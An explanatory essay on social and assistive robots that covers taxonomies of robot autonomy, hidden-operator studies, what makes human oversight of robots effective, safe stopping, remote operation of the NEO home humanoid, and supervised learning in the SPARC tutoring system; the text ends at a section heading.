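# Human oversight, trust and relationships in social and assistive robots

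## What are social and assistive robots, and what does it mean to call one autonomous?

A social robot is a physical machine built to interact with people through speech, gesture, expression or touch. An assistive robot helps a person with a disability, illness or frailty, either by physical work, such as lifting a spoon, or by social support, such as coaching and company. Researchers have tried both kinds in schools, hospitals, care homes and private houses, mostly on a small scale. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (Maure and Bruno, 2025) reviewed 70 studies published between January 2019 and July 2023. Of these studies, 80% paired one person with one robot, 68.6% lasted a single session, and none ran for more than a year. Only 11.4% included anyone aged 65 or over.

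### The robots and the people around them

Feil-Seifer and Matarić (2005), in *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics*, defined the field as the intersection of assistive robotics and socially interactive robotics. They observed that "assistive robot" had come to mean a machine that physically handles or supports a disabled person, and they wanted to include machines that help without touching anyone. Designers of socially interactive robots want good interaction for its own sake, while designers of socially assistive robots want the user to make measurable progress in recovery, rehabilitation or learning. The motivating case was stroke, where a therapist using constraint-induced therapy reminds and coaches the patient to keep using the weakened limb, without needing to touch it. A robot that watches and talks could do some of that work, at much less risk than one that physically moves the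 patient's limb.

That stroke coach is a therapy robot. One tutoring robot in Maure and Bruno's review tells stories to young children and selects each book to suit the child's engagement and progress in language. Paro, a companion robot, is shaped like a baby seal and covered in synthetic fur. A feeding arm scoops up food for someone who cannot manage a spoon, and it need not be social. A home humanoid, such as 1X's NEO, has a head, two arms and a roughly human build so that it can do chores in rooms laid out for people. Whether a home humanoid counts as social or assistive depends on what the household uses it for.

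Each of these robots involves several people besides the user. Carers, teachers and therapists set the robot up and deal with the consequences when it fails. A remote operator may be driving it. One project in Maure and Bruno's review placed a robot in older people's homes so that a caregiver could visit and chat through it every day. Bystanders may have to deal with the robot without having agreed to. In the field study *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), passers-by helped a robot that seemed to be stuck, while two researchers secretly ran it, one driving and the other choosing the phrases on its screen. The manufacturer is also involved, though users easily forget this. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, imagines a household robot that reports its location to its maker at regular intervals, with no setting to turn this off.

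Any of these people may be the overseer, the person who monitors the robot and can correct, override or stop it. Someone with access to a stop button may still oversee the robot poorly.

### When the operator is hidden

The street robot belongs to a long tradition of Wizard of Oz studies, in which a person secretly controls a robot that seems to act by itself. The name comes from the story's wizard, who turns out to be a man behind a curtain. The method lets researchers find out how people would respond to a robot that nobody can build yet, or that would cost too much to build just for a test. In a typical example, *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants worked alongside a small wheeled robot with a gripper while an operator at a desk three metres away triggered its movements, lights and speech. The researchers told participants that the operator was there for monitoring,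 and participants believed the robot was fully autonomous. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), the experimenter likewise performed the food-handling tasks that a finished arm would carry out automatically.

Results from such studies may not carry over to a robot acting alone, mainly because the wizard is more capable than the software that will replace them. In *Wizard of Oz Studies in HRI*, Riek (2012) reviewed 54 experiments in human-robot interaction from 2001 to 2011. Researchers limited what the wizard could make the robot do or say in 90.7% of them, but limited what the wizard could recognise in only 11%, so most of these robots could hear and understand people as well as a human adult can. Few researchers reported measuring the wizard's errors (3.7%) or training the wizard beforehand (5.4%), so a reader usually cannot tell how reliable the simulated robot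 was.

Maure and Bruno point out that a human operator recognises speech almost perfectly, whereas software struggles with background noise, groups and children's voices. Among the studies in their review that involved school-age or younger children, the robot handled hearing by itself in 10%, a human handled it in 30%, and the rest did without it. They also found fully autonomous robots in 82.6% of laboratory studies but only 62.2% of studies in real settings, even though a hidden operator is easier to arrange in a laboratory. They explain this by saying that laboratories are quiet and predictable enough for the software to cope. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the association between setting and autonomy was not statistically significant. Their search ended in July 2023 and found no robot holding open-ended conversations through a large language model, so the gap between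 software and human operators in hearing and talking may well be narrower now.

Some researchers go further and argue that a Wizard of Oz study involves no human-robot interaction, only two people interacting through a machine. That seems too strong. Such a study can help show whether a patient would like a robot to remind her about her exercises. It can't show whether she would still listen to the robot after it had misheard her six times, because the wizard listens in the robot's place and so removes those errors.

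Participants rarely learn in advance that a human is operating the robot. In 22 of Maure and Bruno's studies, a human did some or all of the robot's sensing or acting. In eight of these, the user was the operator and so knew. Users knew in only two of the other 14, and in both the operator's face appeared on the robot's screen.

Hidden operators also illustrate the difference between trust and trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a robot when something is at stake, such as letting it carry hot soup or taking a pill it offers. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the robot, and of the people behind it, that make such trust deserved. Either can exist without the other. A frightened patient may refuse a walking aid that has never failed, while another may confide in a charming companion robot whose maker sells the recordings. A participant in a Wizard of Oz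 study may sincerely come to trust the robot, but the competence that earned this trust is the hidden operator's.

### Why people treat machines socially

Trust in a robot also draws on habits that people formed with one another. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people apply social rules such as politeness and reciprocity to computers, even though they readily agree that a computer is not a person. In a 1997 experiment, participants did more work for a computer that had earlier helped them. This idea is called "computers are social actors". The usual explanation is mindlessness, meaning that people follow a familiar social routine without thinking when a machine uses words, responds to them and does a job that humans normally do. When researchers repeated early experiments about thirty years later, people no longer responded to desktop computers in this way, possibly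 because they had got used to them. Robots give people more to respond to because they move about and turn towards them, and Formosa notes that people attribute human qualities to a machine more readily the more interactive and humanlike it is. It is hard to judge whether this tendency also fades with time, because two out of three studies in the literature last a single session.

People also respond differently to a robot depending on whether they think someone is controlling it. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, report that users who control a robot themselves tend to see it as a tool, while those who encounter one operating independently tend to see it as an agent with its own intentions. They also cite an experiment in which people were less likely to swerve out of the way of an autonomous robot than of a teleoperated one, which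 a person controls directly from a distance. The meaning of "autonomous" therefore matters, but roboticists use the word loosely.

### Autonomy as a single scale

The standard account of robot autonomy is *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014), which defines autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan, and act towards a goal without external control. Its scale has ten levels, from manual control to full autonomy, and each level assigns sensing, planning and acting to the human, the robot or both. At the batch processing level, for example, human and robot both monitor the surroundings, the human sets the goal and the plan, and the robot carries out the plan. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had proposed a ten-level scale for remotely controlled vehicles in 1978, and the Level 0 to Level 5 system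 for self-driving cars is a similar kind of scale.

A scale like this is useful for judging how much of a person's time a robot will take up. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* (2026) still uses the 2014 definition, and notes that a teleoperated robot needs a person for the entire task, while a delivery robot can be left alone between orders.

*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) collects several objections to the assumption that control is a fixed quantity, so that whatever the robot gains the human must give up. One is that adding automation often creates new and mentally demanding work for the operator instead of removing the need for one. Another comes from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose two-dimensional framework allows a system to be highly automated and under a high degree of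 human control at once. In medicine, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) similarly recommends describing a clinical robot on four dimensions: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what its AI can recommend; how far the workflow runs without human input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. A single label would hide the difference between a robot that scores high on the first dimension but leaves every approval to a nurse and one that does not.

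### Six kinds of autonomy

Kim and colleagues studied what researchers in their field, human-robot interaction, mean by "autonomy". They reviewed 500 full research papers from two conferences and two journals that used some form of the word in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 235 stated or implied a definition, but only 98 did so explicitly. Another 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous social robot". The remaining 27 mentioned robot autonomy only when summarising earlier work, or discussed human autonomy.

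This vagueness can make findings seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues point to one study in which greater robot autonomy led to more trust and another in which it led to less. They suspect that both are right, because the first seems to have measured autonomy by how little a human intervened, and the second by how sophisticated the robot's reasoning was.

To resolve this, they separate six forms of autonomy. Operational autonomy is the degree to which the robot runs without a human operator's involvement. This is what most roboticists mean by autonomy; 178 of the 235 papers with a definition used it. Intentional autonomy is the degree to which the robot's own behaviour aims at a goal it represents internally. It doesn't require consciousness or self-awareness; a chess program that picks moves to improve its chance of winning has a high degree of it. Shared autonomy (49 papers) exists where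 human and robot are both intentionally involved, whether they act simultaneously or take turns. Blending their inputs is an engineering problem in its own right.

Non-deterministic autonomy (18 papers) is how much the programmer left open before the robot was switched on. A robot programmed with "forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre" has little of it, while one programmed with "go to the kitchen" and no set route has more. Kim and colleagues say they do not know how to measure this form, because in both cases the code determines what the robot does in a given situation.

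Cognitive autonomy (34 papers) covers reasoning, learning and deciding, including moral reasoning and the ability to disregard a command. Physical autonomy (4 papers) is the freedom to move and to keep operating. A robot that roams the house has more of it than one confined to a pen, and a drone that recharges itself has more than one that must return to a socket.

The counts overlap because a paper could use more than one form of autonomy, and a single researcher classified most of the papers. Only three papers used intentional autonomy. It is one of the two axes on which Kim and colleagues map robots, so their map is better read as a proposal for how the field should talk about autonomy than as a record of current usage.

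The proposal is still a good one, as three of the robots described earlier show. Operational autonomy is on the horizontal axis, so robots further to the right depend less on an operator, and intentional autonomy is on the vertical axis.

- A tutor in a Wizard of Oz study, with a researcher choosing every sentence and gesture, sits at the bottom left. The operator does everything, and without one the robot would stand idle.
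- A feeding arm that locates the food and plans its own path, while the user picks each mouthful by looking at it, sits high up but well to the left. Person and machine are both working towards the same bite.
- A robotic seal on somebody's lap sits far to the right, as nobody operates it. It is also near the bottom if all it does is squeak and wriggle in response to stroking, with no goal in view. Kim and colleagues put a robot that wanders about at random in the same region.

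Compare the seal with the arm. The seal involves less human operation and also less goal-directed activity by the robot. On a single scale of human involvement it would outrank the arm, which is the right answer only if one wants to know whether somebody has to be at the controls. (The seal's place is open to argument. A designer could program a companion to hold its owner's attention, and it would then move up the chart without looking any different from the outside.)

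### Autonomy that changes during use

A robot's level of autonomy can change during operation as the context changes, which Reinmund and colleagues call variable autonomy. Roboticists have worked on this since the 1970s under a confusing range of names, including adjustable, sliding and adaptive autonomy. Sheridan and Verplank's report already distinguished sharing control, where human and computer are active at the same time, from trading it, where they take turns. Trading control is a form of variable autonomy, but sharing it is not necessarily one, because the division of labour may stay the same.

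Their example from care is a robot that helps older people manage their medication. For one person, a spoken reminder at set times is enough. For another, who has dementia, the robot may have to move through the house and take on a wider range of tasks. Over some years, the first person may come to need the same help as the second.

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) describes a system with three levels of autonomy. Its users control robots in a kitchen with their eye movements and brain signals recorded by EEG (electrodes on the scalp). At the lowest level, they steer the robot, select the object and trigger each action. At the middle level, they look at a landmark and the robot drives there by itself. At the highest level, they choose a food or drink and the robot does the rest.

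Every such change can leave a robot with too little autonomy or too much. The medication robot may let someone miss a dose if it has too little, and erode that person's sense of independence if it has too much. Changing autonomy also raises the questions of who may start a change, on what grounds, and who is responsible for an accident if control has just shifted unexpectedly. Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on variable autonomy and found hardly any qualitative evidence of what it is like to live or work with a robot whose autonomy varies. This gap is serious for care robots because a loss of independence is unlikely to show up in measures of task performance.

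### The robot's autonomy and the user's

Human autonomy is a person's capacity to direct their own life. Formosa argues that people often do not lose autonomy when they hand decisions to a machine, although many writers on AI ethics treat human and machine autonomy as a trade-off.

The main example is Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. A robot that makes and brings the tea gives her a choice she didn't have before. If the robot had no operational autonomy, Sally would have to steer it to the kettle by remote control. She would have more control over its path across the room but less over how she spends her afternoon, because she would be driving the robot when she wanted to read. The robot's independence in small matters, such as how to get past a cat without spilling the tea, lets Sally choose to have tea while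 she reads.

Formosa describes three ways a robot might benefit people. It might give them access to more valuable ends. It might also strengthen the abilities that self-direction depends on, for instance by encouraging someone who has lost confidence. And it might help people make choices that are more truly their own, for instance by delaying a drastic command from someone in a rage until that person calms down.

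Formosa sets five possible harms against these benefits. Three are the same effects in reverse: people achieve fewer valuable ends for themselves, their abilities weaken, and their choices become less authentic. The other two are that a person's autonomy becomes more vulnerable and that the robot's conduct disrespects it. The first harm arises when the robot takes over something important, such as deciding which callers to put through or, in a more fanciful example, which school a child should attend. Someone who willingly lets a robot make such decisions still has less control over their life, even if the robot decides well. Abilities can also weaken, since a person who relies on a robot for most decisions may get worse at making them and stop trusting their own judgment.

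These are thought experiments, and Formosa concedes that the overall balance will depend on how people design, regulate and use the robots. But they show that a robot's level of autonomy is not enough to determine whether its user gains or loses. That depends on how much doing the delegated task matters to the user, which varies from person to person. Sally wants the tea and does not care who makes it, but a neighbour whose last remaining household job is making the tea could be worse off with the same robot.

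## What makes human oversight of a robot effective?

Sally can let her robot choose its route past the cat, but somebody still has to notice if the tea is scalding or the robot is about to reverse into her chair. Lawmakers increasingly require this kind of oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for instance, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe mixed evidence on how well people do this. Operators have caught some errors by automated systems, but people also accept bad outputs and override good ones. Developers often build a machine because they hope it will do better than people, yet people then have to check its work.

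### Approving, monitoring and deciding on use

Suppose a care home has a robot that brings residents their meals and medicines. A nurse is "in the loop" if the robot waits for her approval before each action, such as handing over a cup of pills. She is "on the loop" if the robot acts without waiting while she monitors it and can step in, as in supervised autonomy. The home's manager is "in command" if she decides whether the home uses the robot and on what terms, for example only for meals and only during the day.

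None of these roles can replace the others. A nurse who approves every cup has no say in whether the home buys a robot that frightens half the residents. The manager can return the robot, but she is not in the room to intervene when it offers a resident the wrong pills.

Approving everything is also tedious. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 people 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Grading differs from nursing, and the time limit must have contributed, but a nurse who had to approve each of a robot's actions would face much the same problem. Monitoring takes less work per action, but it is hard to keep watching a robot that nearly always does the right thing.

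A fourth conception, meaningful human control, comes from debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions in 2018, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) restates. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design or use to understand what the system can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

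A robot tracks a person's reasons if it would have acted differently had those reasons been different. Suppose a man closes his mouth because he has had enough soup. A feeding arm tracks his reason if it stops now and would have carried on had he wanted more. He may also have a longer-term reason, such as wanting to go on feeding himself for as long as he can. Baum and colleagues, following Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, call the first kind of reason proximal and the second distal. An arm that responds perfectly to every opening and closing of his mouth still fails to track his distal reason if it does all the feeding itself.

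Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms. It seems better to keep meaningful human control separate, because it is a property of the whole arrangement of robot, designers and users, and can exist while nobody is watching. Having someone watch the robot also doesn't guarantee it. A nurse who presses "approve" two hundred times a shift, with no idea how the robot tells one resident from another, is in the loop but lacks the understanding that tracing requires.

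### Four conditions on the overseer

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. Their first condition is causal power, meaning that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives the overseer only what they call a pseudo-option. The second condition is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, including what the robot is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help.

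Self-control, the third condition, means that the overseer can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Someone who hits the stop button by reflex still has self-control, but someone whose mind has wandered after three dull hours does not. The fourth condition, fitting intentions, means that the overseer wants to reduce risk while giving due weight to the interests of users and others. On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions.

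A six-year-old with a tutoring robot does badly on most of these conditions. She has causal power only if she can reach the stop button, and the robot may not understand her if she shouts "stop", because speech software recognizes children's speech poorly. She can tell that the robot has pinched her finger, but not that it has taught her something false, because she doesn't yet know the subject. She may be strongly tempted to push the stop button for fun, which Sterz and colleagues give as an example of a real but unattractive option. She may also refuse to stop a robot that she likes. It is sensible to let a child end a session whenever she wants, but an adult still has to oversee the robot.

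Someone with dementia may meet the conditions for overseeing one task but not another, or meet them in the morning but not in the evening. A woman who has forgotten whether she took her tablets can't check whether the robot is right to offer her more, but she can still know that she doesn't want it to touch her, intend to keep it away, and push its arm aside. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree that depends on the context, so her poor oversight of medicines doesn't justify ignoring her wishes about touch. Even on a day when she couldn't oversee anything, her refusal would still be a reason the robot ought to track.

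The busy nurse has the knowledge and usually the right intentions, but she lacks time and may be two corridors away. Tiredness weakens her self-control and her understanding of what is going on. She is also prone to automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. Another problem is what Sterz and colleagues call a role conflict. If she needs the robot to get twenty breakfasts out by eight o'clock, she has a reason not to stop it. She has another reason if the home makes her file a report after every override.

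A remote operator probably understands the robot better than any of the others do, but he sees the room only through the robot's cameras, and his commands may arrive late. If the connection drops, he has no causal power, however alert and well-meaning he is. Long monitoring shifts are monotonous, and his employer may want him to finish the job quickly.

Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each condition is enough, which is reasonable because a robot that tells stories needs less oversight than one that lifts people. But an overseer can meet all four conditions fairly well and still miss things, so it helps to count how many problems the overseer misses.

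### Catches, misses and false alarms

Suppose the care-home robot performs 1,000 actions in a week, and 10 of them are unsafe, such as handing a hot drink to someone who cannot hold it. The nurse catches 90% of the unsafe actions and interrupts 5% of the 990 safe ones. She stops 9 unsafe actions, misses 1, and interrupts about 50 safe ones (0.05 × 990 = 49.5). Only about 15% of her interruptions are justified (9 out of 58.5).

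This overseer is good at her job, but she is usually wrong when she steps in. Her checks delay the residents' lunch, and after a few weeks she may start to let the robot carry on when she is unsure. She would then raise fewer false alarms, but she would probably also catch fewer real errors.

The table shows variations of the example. The tired nurse catches 60% of unsafe actions instead of 90%. In the third and fourth rows, 4 of the 10 unsafe movements are over before anyone could react. These figures are made up. A tired nurse's false alarms might also change, but the table holds them constant for simplicity.

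| Situation | Unsafe actions stopped in time | Unsafe actions not stopped in time | Safe actions interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert nurse | 9 | 1 | 49.5 |
| Tired nurse | 6 | 4 | 49.5 |
| Alert nurse, 4 movements too quick | 5.4 | 4.6 | 49.5 |
| Tired nurse, 4 movements too quick | 3.6 | 6.4 | 49.5 |
| Alert nurse, only 1 unsafe action in 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 |

Fatigue quadruples the number of unsafe actions that an overseer fails to stop. Quick movements weaken oversight slightly more than fatigue does, and staying alert doesn't help with them. If a nurse needs one second to notice a problem and press the stop button, and a robot's arm completes its swing in 0.6 seconds, she will press the button after the arm has hit someone. Even an arm moving at half a metre per second travels half a metre before her command takes effect. For movements like these, a built-in limit on speed or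 force protects people better than an overseer can.

In the last row, the robot has improved. Residents are much safer, but fewer than 2% of the nurse's interruptions are now justified, and she could watch for weeks without seeing anything go wrong. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system is this reliable, and that people who do so without bad consequences can develop "learned carelessness". They suggest training that deliberately exposes overseers to system errors. Limiting which actions need a human check also helps. For example, the robot could ask the nurse about medicines but not about sandwiches.

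### When stopping is dangerous

So far a false alarm has cost only time. With some robots, it can injure someone.

A robot vacuum cleaner is easy to stop safely because it stays on the carpet when the power goes off. A humanoid on two legs needs its motors to keep making small corrections to stay upright, so it falls if the power is cut, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button. Safely stopping a robot that is lifting a woman out of bed is harder still. It drops her if its arms go limp, and if they lock, she may be stuck in mid-air with a metal forearm against her ribs.

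Engineers therefore try to identify a safe state, which the robot can reach from whatever it is doing and remain in without exposing anyone to unacceptable risk. Sometimes the power should be cut immediately. In other cases the robot should come to a controlled stop first, and sometimes its motors have to stay on afterwards. A humanoid might crouch or sit before switching off. The lifting robot should keep its grip until it has lowered the woman to the bed. If a feeding arm has a spoon in somebody's mouth, withdrawing slowly may be safer than freezing.

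All of these except the immediate power cut rely on working motors and sensors, which may be the parts that have failed. A columnist in Mint, an Indian newspaper, described a humanoid that lost its remote connection during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing. It collapsed onto its back and thrashed so much that staff had to pin it down to switch it off. She concluded that home robots need a physical emergency stop that cuts power to movement and doesn't depend on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's software.

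Cutting the power is right for a robot lying on its back. But if someone had cut the power while the humanoid was still standing, it would have fallen anyway, and a robot carrying a person would have dropped her. A humanoid at home needs a controlled stop for ordinary use and a power cut for when the controlled stop fails, and the household has to know the difference between them. It also needs a built-in response to a lost connection, because a remote operator can do nothing without one.

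### NEO and its remote operators

1X opened orders for its humanoid robot, NEO, in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. NEO is 168 centimetres tall and wears a knitted suit. Its soft body and low weight of 30 kilograms should make a fall less harmful. It also moves slowly, according to Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. Its slow speed gives an overseer more time to react.

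1X promised that NEO would manage basic tasks alone from the first day, such as fetching things and turning off lights. In the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) wrote that owners can schedule a session with a "1X Expert" for anything the robot doesn't know. The expert is an employee who operates the robot remotely while the company collects data to train it. It is unclear how much of the work these experts will do at first. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that NEO would do most things in the home autonomously when it shipped, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. According to The Jerusalem Post, he admitted that people would do most of the work remotely at first.

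A robot does not necessarily become dexterous or safe when a human takes over. In the Wall Street Journal's demonstration, a human operator controlled everything the robot did. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it almost fell while closing the dishwasher. Some of this may be due to the controls. Road to VR points out that an operator with an ordinary virtual-reality headset can't feel whether an object is soft or fragile. There is probably a delay as well.

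SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article from late 2026, gives the fullest account of the safeguards. The expert can connect only after the owner schedules a session and then lets them in by voice or phone. While the expert is connected, rings of light where the robot's ears would be change colour (to blue, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*). The expert sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye height and can also hear through the robot. The owner can end the session at any time.

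1X also says that it will blur people in the picture and let owners mark rooms as off limits. SMARTmania points out that blurring people does not hide letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom cannot clean it. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes the no-go zones differently, saying the robot may not enter them under remote control, which would still let it clean the bathroom by itself.

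An owner who sits in the kitchen and watches has a good chance of overseeing the expert effectively, because she can see the lights, knows what she asked for and can end the session. But a large part of NEO's appeal is that it does the chores while people are out, and then she can see neither the lights nor the robot. Even when she is at home, her causal power is limited, because she can't take back what the expert has already seen.

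In 2020, development versions of the Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes to train its software. Gig workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures, some of which, including one of a woman on a toilet, ended up in closed social media groups. The testers had consented to the data collection, and the companies involved said that the sharing broke their contracts. 1X says that NEO works without data sharing, that owners can opt out of having their data used for training, and that the company doesn't sell the data. Børnich concedes that there is always a risk of security breaches.

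By late 2026, there was little independent evidence of how any of this works in customers' homes. 1X started production at its factory in Hayward, California, in the spring, and heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that the first robots were going to internal use and research. Employees had priority to try them at home, according to SMARTmania. 1X planned its first deliveries to US customers for 2026, but at the end of November Dagens PS's *Robotmiljonären köper lyxstuga för 89 miljoner* found no confirmation that they had begun. Other markets are due to follow from 2027.

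1X is not the only company whose robots need human help. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that robots from Figure, a rival company, completed 56% of their household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. At that rate somebody has to step in often, even though failing to make a bed is rarely unsafe.

### Who oversees whom?

When NEO works alone, the owner oversees the robot. When an expert drives it, the expert controls the robot and the owner oversees the expert, as the expert's employer presumably does too. The expert can see the owner's home and everyone in it. A visiting friend may not know what blue ears mean, and a child can't give meaningful consent. In TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), the lawyer Kathleen McGee points out that the data would include video of the whole household,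 including children, and that a subpoena or an intruder might expose recordings the owner thought were private.

Operators need protection too. *Exploring the ethical, legal, and social implications of cybernetic avatars* (Shineha, 2026) describes a café in Japan where staff serve customers through remotely operated robots called OriHime. Some customers thought nobody was behind the robot and made offensive remarks, which the operator could hear. A light that shows a household when someone is watching therefore also reminds people to be polite, because someone is listening. Wizard of Oz researchers have good reasons to hide the operator in a short experiment, but doing so is much harder to defend in a home or a café.

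### Blame without control

Critics of human oversight worry that its real function is to supply someone to blame. Suppose a care home appoints a nurse to oversee twelve robots, gives her a button that works only after a delay, and names her in the incident report when a resident gets hurt. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, she was not morally responsible for preventing the injury, because she lacked causal power and probably knowledge. But they warn against reading their definition as a legal one. They also allow for shared responsibility, so the home is responsible too if it could have foreseen and prevented the injury.

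In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how restricting an overseer's options affects how responsible the overseer feels. Their 274 participants watched ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone that got into trouble, and had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always listed six actions, but depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out unsafe ones until four, two or one remained. The correct action remained available in each of the first nine rounds, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash.

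Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible than those with two, four or six, and also felt that they knew less and had less causal influence. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. Decisions were more accurate only in the single-action group, where the software had in effect already decided. Across all four groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

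Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn that designers might be tempted to leave in a pseudo-choice just to keep people feeling responsible. This warning deserves more emphasis than they give it, because in the last round people with more buttons felt more responsible for a crash that nobody could have prevented, whether they had one button or six. Felt responsibility seems to have depended on the appearance of choice rather than actual power over the outcome. This would suit a company looking for a scapegoat, because its overseers might blame themselves.

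The experiment was limited because its participants were online volunteers without relevant training and no real drone could crash. A nurse who knows the resident may feel responsible regardless of how many controls she has. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, which does not establish how much responsibility they deserved. Still, it gives a reason not to treat overseers' own sense of responsibility as evidence that they have real control.

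### Overseeing before the robot acts

Baum and colleagues build on Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Live monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up, because the more a person delegates, the less she can monitor without giving up the benefit of delegating. Baum and colleagues therefore move much of the oversight to the planning and teaching done before the system acts, and also put more weight on inspection and learning afterwards.

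In their version, the person in charge writes a "normative agenda" in advance. It sets out the rules, constraints and values under which the system works, and the conditions under which it must hand over to a human. Afterwards she reviews the logs and revises the agenda. A human assistant would pick up many of the unstated priorities through training and conversation, but nobody can count on an AI system to do so, so she has to state them explicitly.

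Their example is a software agent that handles a researcher's email, but the idea also applies to a care robot. Before the robot starts work, the woman who will live with it, her daughter and a nurse might agree that it may remind her about tablets but never hand them over. If the woman refused twice, the robot would stop asking and tell the nurse. It would never enter the bathroom while she was in there, and it would call for help if she hadn't got up by ten. NEO's scheduled sessions and no-go zones are a simple agenda of this sort. The nurse would then handle a few calls a day, each with a reason, instead of watching 1,000 actions.

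This answers the scapegoat objection better than a bigger stop button does, because it gives people influence when they have time to think, but it doesn't fully answer it. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets the agenda must answer for the results even without being at fault, because they could have taken precautions earlier. That seems fair for a care home with lawyers and an engineer, but harsh for a daughter who ticked six boxes in an app, if the manufacturer decided which boxes there were. Baum and colleagues also discuss the risk that an agenda creates an illusion of control. Its author may leave something out, the system may misapply or break a rule, or nobody may read the logs.

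Because a robot can injure people, less of its oversight can also be left until after it has acted. If an email agent sends a rude reply, its owner can apologise and add a rule, but revising the agenda won't undo a broken hip. Baum and colleagues intend advance planning to work alongside live intervention, and a robot that carries people needs both in place before its first lift. The manufacturer has to decide in advance what the arms do if the connection fails halfway between the bed and the chair, since neither the nurse nor the woman being carried will be able to decide then.

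## Can a teacher or therapist supervise a robot while it works?

A robot that lifts people can injure someone before anyone has time to react. A tutoring robot's mistakes are usually milder, such as congratulating a child at the wrong moment, and it can often wait a few seconds before acting. Supervised autonomy uses that time to let a person check the robot's choice. The robot senses what is going on, picks an action and shows it to a supervisor, usually on a tablet. The supervisor then has a short time to veto or replace the action. If she does nothing, the robot goes ahead.

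This is less work than approving every action, because the supervisor only has to respond when she disagrees. It is also safer than watching the robot and stopping it afterwards, because she sees the action before it happens. The drawback is that silence doesn't always mean agreement. The robot also carries on if the supervisor is still thinking or has turned round to deal with another child.

### Learning from the supervisor

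Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, tested a form of supervised autonomy in which the supervisor's decisions also train the robot. They call it SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies). The robot starts untrained, and the supervisor, whom they call the teacher, chooses everything it does, as in a Wizard of Oz study. The software stores her choices and soon starts to suggest actions. As the suggestions improve, she should need to step in less often, so control gradually passes to the robot.

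In reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, a machine tries actions and learns from its errors. This works best when errors do little harm, so engineers often train the machine in simulation. But no simulator reproduces children's behaviour well enough, and a child who has lost trust in a robot may not give it another chance. SPARC needs fewer bad experiences because the teacher can stop a poor action before the child sees it.

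In the experiment, children played a food-chain game on a large touchscreen, across from a small humanoid robot called NAO. The software described each moment with 210 numbers between 0 and 1, including the animals' energy, the distances between items on the screen and how recently the child had touched something. The robot had 655 possible actions. Most involved pointing at a particular animal or moving it, and the rest were encouragement, congratulations and reminders of the rules.

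With so many numbers, no two moments in the game are alike, so the software has to compare them using only the numbers that matter. The teacher marked these on her tablet when she chose an action. The software then stored the action, the values of the marked numbers, and a reward, which was positive for actions she chose or accepted and negative for those she refused. Twice a second, it found the stored case for each action that was most similar to the current moment, and used that case to estimate the reward the action would earn now. If the highest estimate was high enough, the robot proposed the corresponding action.

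If the teacher moves a hungry mouse towards some wheat and marks both as relevant, the software will find a close match the next time the mouse is hungry and the wheat is nearby, whatever the eagle is doing, and suggest the same move. If the teacher refuses the suggestion because the child is about to feed the mouse anyway, the software stores this as a negative case, which makes the same suggestion less likely in similar moments. Some of the 210 numbers record how long ago something happened, so the software can also learn when to act.

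### The food-chain experiment

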